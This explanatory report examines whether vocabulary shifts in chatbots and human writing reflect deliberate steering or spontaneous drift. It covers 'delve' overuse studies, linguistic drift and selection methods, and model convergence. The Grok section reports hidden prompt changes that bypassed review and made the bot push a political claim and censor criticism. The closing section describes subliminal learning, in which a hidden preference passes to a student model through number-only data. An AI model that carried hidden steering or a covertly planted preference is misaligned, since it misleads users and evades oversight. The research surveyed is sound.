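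They then had ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, and these became the "focal words". "Mash" had increased tenfold in published abstracts but was not among the 21. "Delves" had the steepest rise, from 0.21 to 14.38 per million, and "aligns" the gentlest, from 1.55 to 5.68. Counting forms of the same word once reduces the list to 14. A search for lexical steering could not use the same filter, since it would probably have removed "traffic fee" along with "omicron".

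Juzek and Ward next considered whether ChatGPT overuses the focal words because it reproduces its training data. That data is secret, so they examined texts it probably includes, namely scientific abstracts, Wikipedia and a collection of mostly news text. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT's abstracts and at most 3.2 times per million in any of these texts. They conclude that training data is probably not the cause, but their figures contain exceptions. "Boasts" was more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's abstracts, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" were more common in preprint abstracts from other sciences.

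Another hypothesis was that the words come from the regional English of the people who rate models' answers, such as Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in an international collection of English. But the collection has only about a million words for most varieties, and many focal words normally occur only once or twice in that much text, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference.

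To test whether the design of language models is responsible, they used the base version of Meta's Llama 2 and the chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and preference training. For each, they measured per-word entropy, which is lower when a text is less surprising to the model.

| | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Abstracts by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

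ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly less predictable than the human ones for the base version, and clearly more predictable for the chat version. Both versions have the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the later training. But the test can't separate preference training from other fine-tuning, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in more than their focal words.

If preference training is the cause, human raters should prefer texts that contain the words. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts on the same research, one with focal words and one without. Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without the words, but the difference was not significant. They clearly disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because the word was already notorious. In the other pairs, they slightly preferred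 the versions with focal words, again not significantly. The researchers suspect that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words made some abstracts worse.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem. The researchers first had the base and chat versions of a newer Llama model continue 9,853 half-abstracts, and compared the results to see which words the later training had made more common. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the chat model used it 51.4 times. Earlier studies had linked 32 words to AI, and the chat model used 28 of them more often than the base model did. The researchers then had the chat model write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, letting the favoured words vary naturally. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired a version that had many of those words with one that had few.

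Companies often hire raters in poorer countries, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants there, mostly in Africa. They excluded nearly half for inattention and similar problems, which left 4,039 choices. Participants preferred the version with more favoured words 52.4% of the time (*p* < 0.01).

That *p*-value treats every choice as independent, although each participant made up to 20 choices. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between abstracts, and report a *z*-score of 33.2. But this score tests whether the share differs from zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which is not significant by the usual standard. In pairs containing "nuanced", participants chose the richer version 46.6% of the time,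 compared with 54.5% in the remaining pairs. The researchers noticed this difference only after seeing the data.

Preference training is still the most plausible explanation for "delve", but the comparisons between base and chat models support it better than the experiments with raters do. Even if raters have a real preference of two or three points, the researchers still have to assume that training amplifies it into overuse many times larger. OpenAI could check the equivalent step for goblins by looking up the scores.

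Changes between versions are just as hard to explain from outside. When Juzek and Ward gave GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, the same summaries, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 per million words, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365. They suggest that OpenAI may have intervened, that raters may have reacted against "delve", or that reusing the old summaries may have distorted the result, but the counts would look much the same in each case.

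### Two deliberate changes

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users who address it on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The country's government strongly denies the allegation. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then added a monologue about attacks on white farmers. These replies continued for a few hours.

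In a statement quoted by 404 Media, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" made to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI also admitted that the change had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company did not identify the person responsible. The phrase "rogue employee" in the headline of CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok’s unprompted white genocide mentions* comes from Grok's replies, which the article quotes. A chatbot's account of its own instructions is poor evidence, since chatbots often make things up.

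Outsiders suspected that Grok had been given an instruction before xAI confirmed it. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about white genocide. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that chatbot answers normally vary but these kept making nearly identical points. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear far more often than intended.

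An analyst could quantify both of her clues by counting the replies to unrelated questions that contained the phrase and measuring how similar those replies were. But the news reports give only examples, and the replies soon disappeared from X. *@GrokSet* (2026), a dataset of conversations with Grok on X, warns that moderators may have removed the worst failures before collection. A corpus collected after such an incident could therefore understate it or miss it.

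After the incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could review every change, but the published record has gaps. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies partly on a line in the prompt, and the programmer Simon Willison found that the line was missing from the published history. In August 2026, xAI's code-sharing page showed that the prompts were last updated in November 2025.

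The other deliberate change was a public demonstration in 2024. Researchers at Anthropic had found a "feature" (a combination of artificial neurons) inside Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when the model processes mentions or pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, they turned up this feature and let the public try the result for 24 hours. The model then mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

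Anthropic says it did not add a system prompt or train the model on new examples. If a company made such a change secretly, an investigator could not detect it from a published prompt or from the kind of training records used to solve the goblin case, and would need to examine the running model itself.

### The cases compared

| | Goblins | "Delve" and related words | Grok on South Africa | Golden Gate Claude |
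|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | Noticed after one release, then grew over later ones | Abrupt in abstracts after ChatGPT's release, though most of the words were already rising | Within hours of a change to the prompt | As soon as Anthropic turned up the feature |
| Concentration | Two-thirds of mentions in 2.5% of responses | Studied mainly in scientific writing | Replies on X, including to unrelated questions | One special version of the model |
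| Direction | Playful creature words, with no political slant | Formal and emphatic words, with no political slant | One political claim | One landmark |
| Spread | To other personalities and a later model | To other companies' models, and probably to some human speech | None reported | None reported |
| Persistence | Months, returning after a partial fix | Years, though individual words rose and fell | A few hours | 24 hours, as planned |
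| How the cause was found | OpenAI searched its training records | Not settled; outside tests point to preference training | xAI disclosed it after users complained | Anthropic announced it |

The deliberate changes were brief and concerned a single subject, while the accidents lasted longer and involved whole families of words. The deliberate changes were brief largely because Anthropic had planned a one-day demonstration and xAI reversed its change after a public outcry. A system prompt instruction that nobody complained about could stay in place for years.

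An abrupt start doesn't separate the two groups either. In Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025), Juzek said the rise of "delve" looked as if "someone pulled a switch", but the available evidence suggests that nobody chose the word.

The sample is also biased towards conspicuous cases, because people investigate what they notice. Suppose ten operators secretly give their chatbots instructions about a city's traffic charge. Nine tell them to say "traffic fee" whenever the subject comes up, and the tenth tells its chatbot to mention the charge in answers about baseball. Users complain about the tenth within hours, its operator admits the instruction, and it becomes the only known case. An analyst who treats it as typical will look for sudden, repetitive and irrelevant remarks, and will find nothing wrong with the other nine chatbots.

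Known accidents are unrepresentative for the same reason. Employees noticed "goblin" because it was funny and out of place. If training had made "traffic fee" 175% more common, in answers that had to name the charge anyway, they might never have thought to count it. None of the four cases involved a choice between two names for the same thing, so they don't show what a shift from "tax" to "fee" would look like.

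Instructions to leave something out are even harder to notice. According to Newsday, someone at xAI had instructed Grok in February 2025 to censor criticism of Musk and President Trump, and a co-founder blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. OpenAI's ban on creature words in Codex was also a deliberate rule about vocabulary, though it was meant to suppress a tic, not to change how people talk. Engadget reports that people discovered the rule by reading the instructions, which OpenAI had left visible in the app. Someone who read only Codex's answers would have had little reason to notice how rarely it used words like "pigeon".

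## Can the course of a change show whether it was imposed or spontaneous?

OpenAI found out why its models mentioned goblins so often by examining training records that outsiders can't read. Someone tracking "traffic fee" in a city's newspapers can see only how the term's frequency changes over time. A term may spread slowly over decades or take over within two or three years. Linguists have tried to use such differences to work out why one form replaced another.

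Their methods address two questions in order. The first is whether chance alone could explain the rise of a new form, in which case there is no further cause to look for. If chance is not enough, something favoured the form. Linguists call any such consistent force selection, whether or not anyone intended it. The second question is whether that force came from outside the population, like an official spelling rule, or from people imitating one another.

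### Change by chance alone

Suppose every journalist who needs a name for the city's charge copies one at random from last year's articles, with no preference for either name. If half of last year's mentions used "fee", this year's share will be close to half, but probably not exactly half. Next year's journalists then copy from this year's articles, and the share shifts again. In this process, called neutral drift, nothing pulls the share back to where it started, so the small changes accumulate until one of the names dies out.

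Geneticists describe the same process in genes with the Wright-Fisher model. If the share is *x* and each year has *N* mentions, the expected share next year is still *x*, and the standard deviation of the change is

√(*x*(1 − *x*) / *N*)

With *x* at 50% and *N* at 100, chance typically shifts *x* by 5 percentage points in one year and about 15 in ten, so a rise of 15 points over a decade could easily happen by chance. With *N* at 10,000, the typical shift is half a point in one year and 1.6 in ten, and the same rise would be practically impossible by chance. In real language, *N* is unknown and depends on the size of the community and how often people encounter the words, so analysts treat it as a measure of how noisy the copying is, not as a count.

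Ahern, Newberry and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary forces in language change*, argued that any claim of selection should first rule out random drift. They simulated a form drifting at random, then grouped the results into longer periods, as linguists do with sparse historical texts. The grouping removed the zigzags and left a smooth S-curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Linguists had often accepted that shape as a sign of selection.

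Drift can also affect language models that learn from their own output. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses simple models that learn word sequences from a corpus, replace some of its documents with generated text, and repeat the process. A word with frequency *p* is missing from a new batch of *M* words with probability (1 − *p*)^*M*. If a word normally occurs twice per million, a batch of a million words has a 14% chance of not containing it. A rare word could therefore vanish from a model's vocabulary by chance, without anyone having removed it.

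### The Frequency Increment Test

Geneticists developed the Frequency Increment Test to check whether drift alone could explain a series of frequencies. The test rescales each change in a form's share, *v*, between two dates, *t*:

*Y*ᵢ = (*v*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ₋₁) / √(2*v*ᵢ₋₁(1 − *v*ᵢ₋₁)(*t*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ₋₁))

Drift moves a share most when the share is near 50% and when a lot of time passes, and the denominator adjusts for both. Under drift alone, the rescaled changes should scatter around zero with roughly equal spread. Dividing their average by its standard error gives a *t* statistic. The unknown *N* cancels out because it affects the average and the standard error in the same proportion.

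In these invented series, "traffic fee" goes from 40% to 60% of all mentions of the charge over five years.

| Yearly share of "fee" (%) | *t* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 44, 43, 50, 53, 60 | 2.7 | 0.054 |
| 40, 43, 48, 51, 56, 60 | 9.0 | below 0.001 |
| 40, 40, 40, 60, 60, 60 | 1.0 | 0.37 |

For the first series, the five rescaled changes are 0.058, −0.014, 0.100, 0.042 and 0.099. Their average is 0.057, with a standard error of 0.021, so *t* is 2.7, which is just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The second series gains the same 20 points more evenly, and its average change is easily significant.

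The third series, in which the whole change happens in a single year, gives the weakest result, although most people would find it the most suspicious. The test detects repeated moves in the same direction, and a sudden switch is only one move. It also assumes that the rescaled changes follow a normal distribution, and four zeros and one large value don't. Analysts usually check normality separately and disregard the test's result if the series fails that check.

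A high *p*-value does not show that drift caused the change, only that drift could have.

### Thirty-six English verbs

Ahern and colleagues applied the test to past-tense verbs that have both a regular and an irregular form, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". From a corpus of American English covering 1810 to 2009, they kept 36 verbs whose two forms each occurred at least 50 times. These verbs had about 704,000 tokens in total.

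They could reject drift for only six verbs. Four of these were becoming irregular ("dove", "woke", "lit" and "snuck") and two regular ("weaved" and "smelled"), though linguists had generally expected irregular verbs to become regular. For "spilled" and "burned", two well-known examples of regularisation, drift was enough to explain the change. Rarer verbs also appeared to drift more, as the model predicts. A version of the study appeared in *Nature* in 2017, with Newberry as first author.

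The result depends on how the analyst groups the years. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 groupings. Some used periods of fixed length, such as ten or twenty years. Others, like the original grouping, varied the length so that each period had about the same number of tokens.

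Most groupings yielded between three and seven verbs under selection, so the broad finding was robust, but the verbs were not always the same. "Light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake" were significant in most groupings, and about ten verbs were never close to significance. For the rest, the result depended on the grouping. Even "sneak" was significant in almost all the groupings with periods of varying length and in none with periods of fixed length.

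The verb "burn" shows how grouping data into periods can hide a change. When the periods vary in length, the first is long and "burned" already makes up 86% of uses in it, so little seems to change afterwards. When the data are grouped by decade, "burned" rises from 36% to 62% and then 82%, which looks much more like strong selection.

Karjus and colleagues then simulated 200-year series in which a new form starts at 5% and has a known advantage. The test reliably detected an advantage of 4% a year, meaning that the odds of the new form grew by 4% annually. At that rate, the form takes about 150 years to go from 5% to 95%. At 10% a year it takes about 60 years, and the test missed more than 90% of these faster changes when the series was grouped into ten periods. Most of the change then falls into about three periods, and the others contain almost no movement. The test would have the same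 problem with a change driven by an AI system since 2022 if the analyst used a long series of yearly figures.

The series used to test "fee" against "tax" should also cover the whole change and stay clear of 0% and 100%. The forms must compete for the same meaning, which they don't always do. Many late uses of "spilt" in the corpus, for example, are adjectives, as in "spilt milk". The force should also stay constant. If it favours one form and later its rival, the two effects cancel out and the test result looks like drift.

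### A model that handles fast changes better

The Frequency Increment Test fails near 0% and 100% partly because its normal approximation allows impossible shares, such as −3%. *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) replaces the normal approximation with a "Beta-with-Spikes" approximation, which spreads the probability over shares between 0% and 100% and adds a spike at each end for the chance that one form has died out or taken over completely.

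The method finds the values of *N* and of *s*, the strength of selection, that make the observed series most likely. It then finds the best *N* with *s* fixed at zero and compares the two fits. The researchers simulate 1,000 series without selection to see how often drift alone would produce a difference that large.

They tested the same 36 verbs, grouping the data into periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Of the 108 results from the Frequency Increment Test, 30 failed the check for normality, which the new method doesn't assume. The new method found selection for "burned" and "spilled" in all three groupings. Of the six verbs that Ahern and colleagues had identified, "light", "wake" and "smell" showed selection in all three groupings, "sneak" in one, and "dive" and "weave" in none. Errors on this scale are in line with the original study's estimated false discovery rate of 30%, or about two verbs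 in six.

The result still depends on the length of the periods used to group the data. For "dream", the *p*-value is 0.002 with ten-year periods and 0.52 with forty-year ones. Guerrero Montero and colleagues suggest that some changes are hard to classify, because people used the forms unpredictably or because strong selection was mixed with large fluctuations.

The method can also look for a date at which *s* changed. It detects a new direction or speed of change, whereas an ordinary change-point test detects a new level. The researchers tried it on five groups of Spanish words whose spelling the Real Academia Española, the official language academy, had reformed. Here *s* refers to the old spelling, so a negative value means that the old spelling was declining.

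| Change in spelling | Reform | Detected | *s* before | *s* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ss" to "s" | 1763 | 1775 | −0.008 | −0.37 |
| "x" to "j" | 1815 | 1825 | −0.29 | −0.07 |
| "y" to "i" | 1815 | 1815 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Accent added | 1881 | 1890 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| Accent dropped | 1881 | 1880 | +0.13 | −0.53 |

Each detected date is within 12 years of the reform, which is fairly close for data in five-year periods. In three groups, the old spelling began to decline, or declined much faster, around the time of the ruling. But "x" and "y" were already disappearing quickly before 1815, and the academy seems to have confirmed a change that writers had largely made. A date that matches an official act is therefore weak evidence that the act caused the change, unless the trend was different before the act.

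The value of *s* also does not identify the force behind a change. It combines ease of pronunciation, prestige, official pressure and anything else that consistently favours a form. To learn about causes, Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared groups of words. Verbs ending in "d" or "t" have an awkward regular past tense, as in "betted", and 9 of 19 such verbs were becoming irregular, compared with 7 of 34 other verbs (*p* = 0.031). Yakura and colleagues used similar logic in their podcast study, comparing words that ChatGPT favours strongly with words it favours less.

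### Outside pressure and imitation

Once drift looks unlikely, the analyst can ask what drove the change. Adoption is exogenous if its source is outside the population, such as an academy or the mass media, and endogenous if people pick up the form from one another. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use to study how new products spread, includes both kinds of adoption.

Let ρ be the share of people who have switched from "traffic tax" to "traffic fee". In a short time *dt*, each person who has not yet switched has a probability *a* *dt* of switching because of an outside source. The same person has a probability *b*ρ *dt* of switching because of other people. The second probability grows with ρ, since there are more people to copy. Multiplying the sum by the share still to switch, 1 − ρ, gives

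*d*ρ/*dt* = (*a* + *b*ρ)(1 − ρ)

If nobody imitates anyone, *b* is zero and the change is fastest on the first day, when the most people are left to persuade, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. If there is no outside source, *a* is zero and the curve is a symmetric S, which needs a few initial users to start and is steepest at 50%. When both are present, the speed peaks at ρ = (*b* − *a*)/2*b*, so the change never accelerates if *a* is at least as large as *b*. Most of the information about the source is therefore at the beginning of the curve, where the word is rare and the counts are least reliable.

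Ghanbarnejad, Gerlach and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change*, used the model to estimate what proportion of all switches an outside source caused. When the share of users is ρ, the outside source accounts for *a*/(*a* + *b*ρ) of new switches. Averaging this over the whole change, from ρ = 0 to ρ = 1, gives the exogenous share:

*G* = ∫₀¹ *a*/(*a* + *b*ρ) *d*ρ = (*a*/*b*) ln((*a* + *b*)/*a*)

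One line of the paper swaps the labels of the two terms, but *a* is the exogenous one.

If *a* and *b* are equal, *G* is ln 2, or about 0.69. The split is uneven because imitation works at full strength only when everyone has switched, and until then *b*ρ is smaller than *a*. Halfway through the change, the outside source still causes two-thirds of new switches. For an even split overall, *b* has to be about 2.5 times *a*. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.5, *G* is 0.2 × ln 6, or about 0.36, so imitation causes most of the switches.

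That calculation assumes everyone is in contact with everyone else. Ghanbarnejad and colleagues simulated the same *a* and *b* in a network where people copy only their own contacts and some people have far more contacts than others. The true exogenous share was 0.40, and fitting the Bass curve gave 0.42. A cruder method, which only compares the fit of a curve for outside influence alone with that of a curve for imitation alone, wrongly indicated that the outside source was stronger.

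### Spelling reforms and Russian names

The researchers also examined scanned books from Google's collection. In 1996, a reform of German spelling replaced "ß" with "ss" after short vowels, and schools had to teach the new rule. An earlier reform, in 1901, had changed many words in the opposite direction. The fitted value of *a* is 0.229 for 1996 and 0.218 for 1901, and *b* is zero for both. At those rates, half of all usage switches in about three years. Many Germans opposed the 1996 reform, and the dispute reached the constitutional court, but the curve for books shows almost no sign of the opposition. Publishers may have followed the rule regardless of what their authors thought.

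The spelling of Russian surnames in the Latin alphabet changed differently. "Kolmogorov" was once also written "Kolmogoroff" and "Kolmogorow". For 50 such names in English, the fitted values are zero for *a* and 0.099 for *b*, so the "v" spelling would take about 44 years to go from 10% to 90%. Official systems recommended "v", but the first international agreement dates from around 1950, half a century after the change began. Imitation among authors is a plausible explanation.

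These cases suggest that the method can recognise extremes, but the results for the English verbs are less clear. Most of the verbs appeared to change mainly through imitation, but resampling the data showed that for some, such as "cleave", almost any value of *G* was possible.

The Bass model also does not account for chance. It attributes every rise to *a* or *b*, so an analyst who skips the test for drift will get a value of *G* even for a word that only drifted. For example, Ghanbarnejad and colleagues attribute the rise of "spilled" mostly to imitation, and Guerrero Montero and colleagues found clear selection. But Ahern and colleagues could not rule out drift, and if the word only drifted, Ghanbarnejad and colleagues' figure is meaningless.

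### Academies, dictionaries and changes nobody ordered

A larger comparison, *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (Amato, Lacasa and colleagues, 2018), covers 2,541 changes in English and Spanish books between 1800 and 2008. It divides them into those ordered by the Spanish academy, those promoted by American dictionaries, and those that no institution directed.

In their model, each new use of a word comes from one of three kinds of writer. A proportion *c* are committed to one form whatever happens. Of the others, a proportion γ follow an institution, and the rest copy at random from existing text, as in neutral drift. If the committed writers prefer the new form, its share *n* develops as

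*n*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*)(1 − γ)*n*(*t*) + (1 − *c*)γ*E* + *c*

Here *E* is 1 if the institution backs the new form and ½ if it is impartial. If committed writers keep the old form, the final *c* is omitted.

| Change | Number of cases | Institutional influence γ | Committed writers *c* | Form they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings of the Spanish academy | 23 | 0.2 | 0.006 | Old |
| American spellings in dictionaries | 900 | 0.02 | 0.003 | Old |
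| "Sólo" for "solo" ("only") | 1 | 0.003 | 0.02 | New |
| Spanish past subjunctive in "-ra" for "-se" | 1,571 | Near zero | 0.005 | New |
| American for British words, such as "garbage" for "rubbish" | 46 | Near zero | 0.002 | New |

The academy's rulings took effect by far the fastest. With γ at 0.2, the new spelling gains about 20% of the remaining usage each year, so the gap halves in about three years. With γ at 0.02, halving it takes 34 years. For the German reforms, values of *a* around 0.22 also close about 20% of the gap each year, so two studies with different models and languages found nearly the same speed for an official spelling rule.

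It is tempting to read γ as a measure of institutional pressure that comes from the curve alone. But when an institution and committed writers favour the same form, the equation becomes

*n*(*t* + 1) = 1 − (1 − *c*)(1 − γ)(1 − *n*(*t*))

Swapping *c* and γ leaves the curve unchanged. The subjunctive in "-ra", with γ near zero and *c* at 0.005, therefore follows the same curve as a form with no committed writers and an institution promoting it with γ at 0.005. Amato and colleagues set *E* to ½, which represents an impartial institution, because historical records showed that no institution took sides. Such an institution would pull usage towards an even split, but "-ra" rose from about 20% to 80% without stopping at 50%, so they got a γ near zero.

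The second and third rows show the same problem. According to the published figures, American spellings and "sólo" both close 2.3% of the distance to their final level each year. The researchers attribute the first change mainly to dictionaries and the second mainly to committed writers, but they could not have distinguished these causes by the speed of the curve.

The comparison does establish that a public ruling by a recognised authority can change printed usage much faster than the other changes in the sample happened. The sample is selective, because Amato and colleagues studied only changes known to have occurred and left out those in which drift may have dominated.

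### Applying these methods to AI

The release of a chatbot is an outside force on the public's vocabulary, like mass media in Ghanbarnejad and colleagues' scheme. This holds whether the company chose the words the chatbot overuses or never noticed them, so a high *G* would not be evidence of intent. Nor would it show that the chatbot was the cause, since new road signs or a newspaper's style guide would also contribute to *a*.

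AI also makes the two sources harder to tell apart. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) describes language models as an additional layer upstream of human choice. They alter which forms people encounter, but people still decide which to use. If a resident drafts a letter to the local paper with a chatbot and a neighbour picks up "traffic fee" from the letter, the Bass model counts the neighbour as an imitator, although the term came from the chatbot. The more AI-written text people read without knowing it, the more of the chatbot's influence will appear in *b*.

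A more serious problem is that the model assumes a constant outside force. An academy's ruling comes close to that because it takes effect on a known date and applies to everyone, but chatbots gained their users over several years. Suppose 10% of residents say "fee" at first and nobody imitates anyone. As more people use the chatbot, its yearly push on those who still say "tax" rises from 0.05 to 0.12 after two years, 0.23 after four and 0.43 after eight. The share who say "fee" then rises from 10% to 23%, 45% and 86% over the same periods. Imitation alone, with *b* at 0.5, would produce the same curve, so an analyst who fitted the Bass model would estimate *G* at about zero, when its true value is 1.

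An operator could produce such a curve on purpose by gradually strengthening an instruction, but growth in the number of users would produce one too. The analyst could reduce the problem by replacing the constant *a* with a measured series, such as the share of residents who use the chatbot each month, though companies rarely publish such detailed figures.

The historical rulings were also public. Teachers and publishers knew what the academy had decided and had reasons to comply, which probably explains much of the speed of those changes. A chatbot's hidden preference has no such authority and reaches people one conversation at a time, so if "traffic fee" spreads more slowly than a spelling reform, that isn't evidence against an outside source.

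The Bass model also assumes that nobody goes back to the old form, which the rise and fall of "delve" contradicts. Fitting the curve only up to the peak would avoid the contradiction, but the analyst would then be choosing the end date after seeing the data.

When a term is still rare, the shape of its curve is even less informative. In *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts*, Area, Moreno-Sandoval and Porta-Zamorano (2026) studied a model in which people adopt a new word through contact, abandon it and sometimes return to it. They proved that as long as few people use the word, its growth within a community depends only on the adoption rate minus the abandonment rate. If residents adopt "traffic fee" at a rate of 0.6 and drop it at 0.4, the total grows just as it would with rates of 0.3 and 0.1. A passing fad and a slow, lasting change can therefore look identical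 at first. Spread between communities depends on a second combination of rates, which does not determine the separate values either.

Area and colleagues also fitted their model to 144 candidate words in the Spanish-language press. Very different rates produced nearly the same curves. When they used the model to predict usage in a country they had left out, a simple baseline with a constant rate did better for 84–94% of the words. They stress that their counts neither confirm nor rule out spread by contact.

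The available series are also short. Fewer than 50 months passed between ChatGPT's release and October 2026, whereas the verb studies covered 200 years. Counting by month gives enough data points, but each month needs enough text. Karjus and colleagues recommend at least about 100 occurrences of the competing forms per period. A month with 40 mentions of "traffic fee" and 60 of "traffic tax" just meets this, but random sampling alone would still move each term's share by about 5 percentage points either way. The tests would count that movement as drift, which makes a real force harder to detect.

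Contested terms such as "fee" and "tax" suit the methods better than style words in one respect, because they compete for the same meaning, as the methods require, while a style word such as "delve" has no single competitor.

Another approach looks at the whole vocabulary and needs no rival word. In *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026) counted how many new words entered the list of most common content words each year in abstracts on arXiv, where scientists post papers before publication. Under neutral copying, this turnover should grow with the length of the list, *y*, roughly as *y*^0.86. A higher exponent suggests that writers favour words that are already popular, and a lower one suggests that they favour novelty.

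The exponent was 1.15 up to 2022 and 0.97 in 2023 and 2024, while overall turnover rose sharply. Both values indicate a modest preference for popular words, though the later one is closer to neutral copying. However, the later value is based on only two years, and a boom in research on language models would bring new words into the list even if people chose words in the same way as before. Bentley and colleagues note that totals of this kind can't show what individual writers were doing.

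Different data would help more than a better fit to the same curve. Area and colleagues call for comparisons between regions and, like Anderson and colleagues, for repeated observations of the same speakers. Such observations could show whether residents who use the chatbot start saying "traffic fee" before their neighbours do.

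## Does the same shift in several AI systems show coordination?

The same shift in several AI systems does not by itself show coordination, which requires a shared plan. Five competing chatbots with a common background could all start to prefer "traffic fee" in the same year without any agreement between their operators.

### What competing models have in common

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* lists several reasons why models from different companies might answer alike. Many leading models probably learn from overlapping web text, especially text from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They also share a basic architecture, learn by predicting the next word, and go through similar fine-tuning and preference training. Companies may also hire raters from the same suppliers, though they disclose little about this.

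A change in anything used to build several models could affect them all. If the council's website replaces "traffic tax" with "traffic fee" and local newspapers follow, every company that collects fresh web text will collect the new term. Their chatbots could then all use the new term even if the companies never spoke to one another.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, traced some of the similarity to the earliest stage of training. In their experiments, prompting alone could bring out a tendency towards similar answers in base models. Fine-tuning data could reveal and amplify this tendency but did not introduce it. If they are right, models could share habits even when their developers used entirely different raters.

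### How similar are their answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They chose 100 of them, had each model answer every request 50 times, and reported the main results for 25 models. They converted the answers into embeddings and calculated the similarity of each pair. A similarity of 1 means that two answers have the same meaning, as far as the embeddings can measure it, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.

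When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, made by rival companies, reached 0.81. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching". Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but did not test either.

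These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers to the same request would be anyway. Answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but that is a weak baseline because they don't share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter one: pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. For example, one answer might compare time to a river and the other to a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The lower end of the range for different models is therefore about what the shared request alone would produce.

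Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. This leaves some similarity unexplained, but that test compared answers from the same model, so it is weak evidence of agreement between companies.

Another measure from Jiang and colleagues does compare companies. They took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 answers to each request and found that these came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if nothing in an answer indicated which model wrote it, and 1 if every model had a completely distinct style.

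Nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these requests would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but did not use the submissions because they suspected AI had written most of them.

For contested terms, an analyst who suspects coordination has to compare the words themselves rather than their meanings. Two answers about the city's charge could mean almost the same thing even if one calls it a "fee" and the other a "tax".

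### Models that learn from other models

Developers often train one model (the "student") on the output of another (the "teacher"), a technique called distillation. The student can pick up words the teacher uses often by imitating text that contains them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also acquire a teacher's preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

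*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal much more often than before.

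Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. Their explanation is that two copies of a model start from the same weights, or internal settings, so imitating the teacher's output also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

Later experiments also found transfer between different models, but it was usually much weaker. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same small model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's favourite animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order, 19% of students did so, with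 a median gain of 0.8 points. Larger gains between different models often required so much extra training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a similar gap between Qwen and Llama models. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats, another copy of Qwen named the cat in 57–80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same sequences named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

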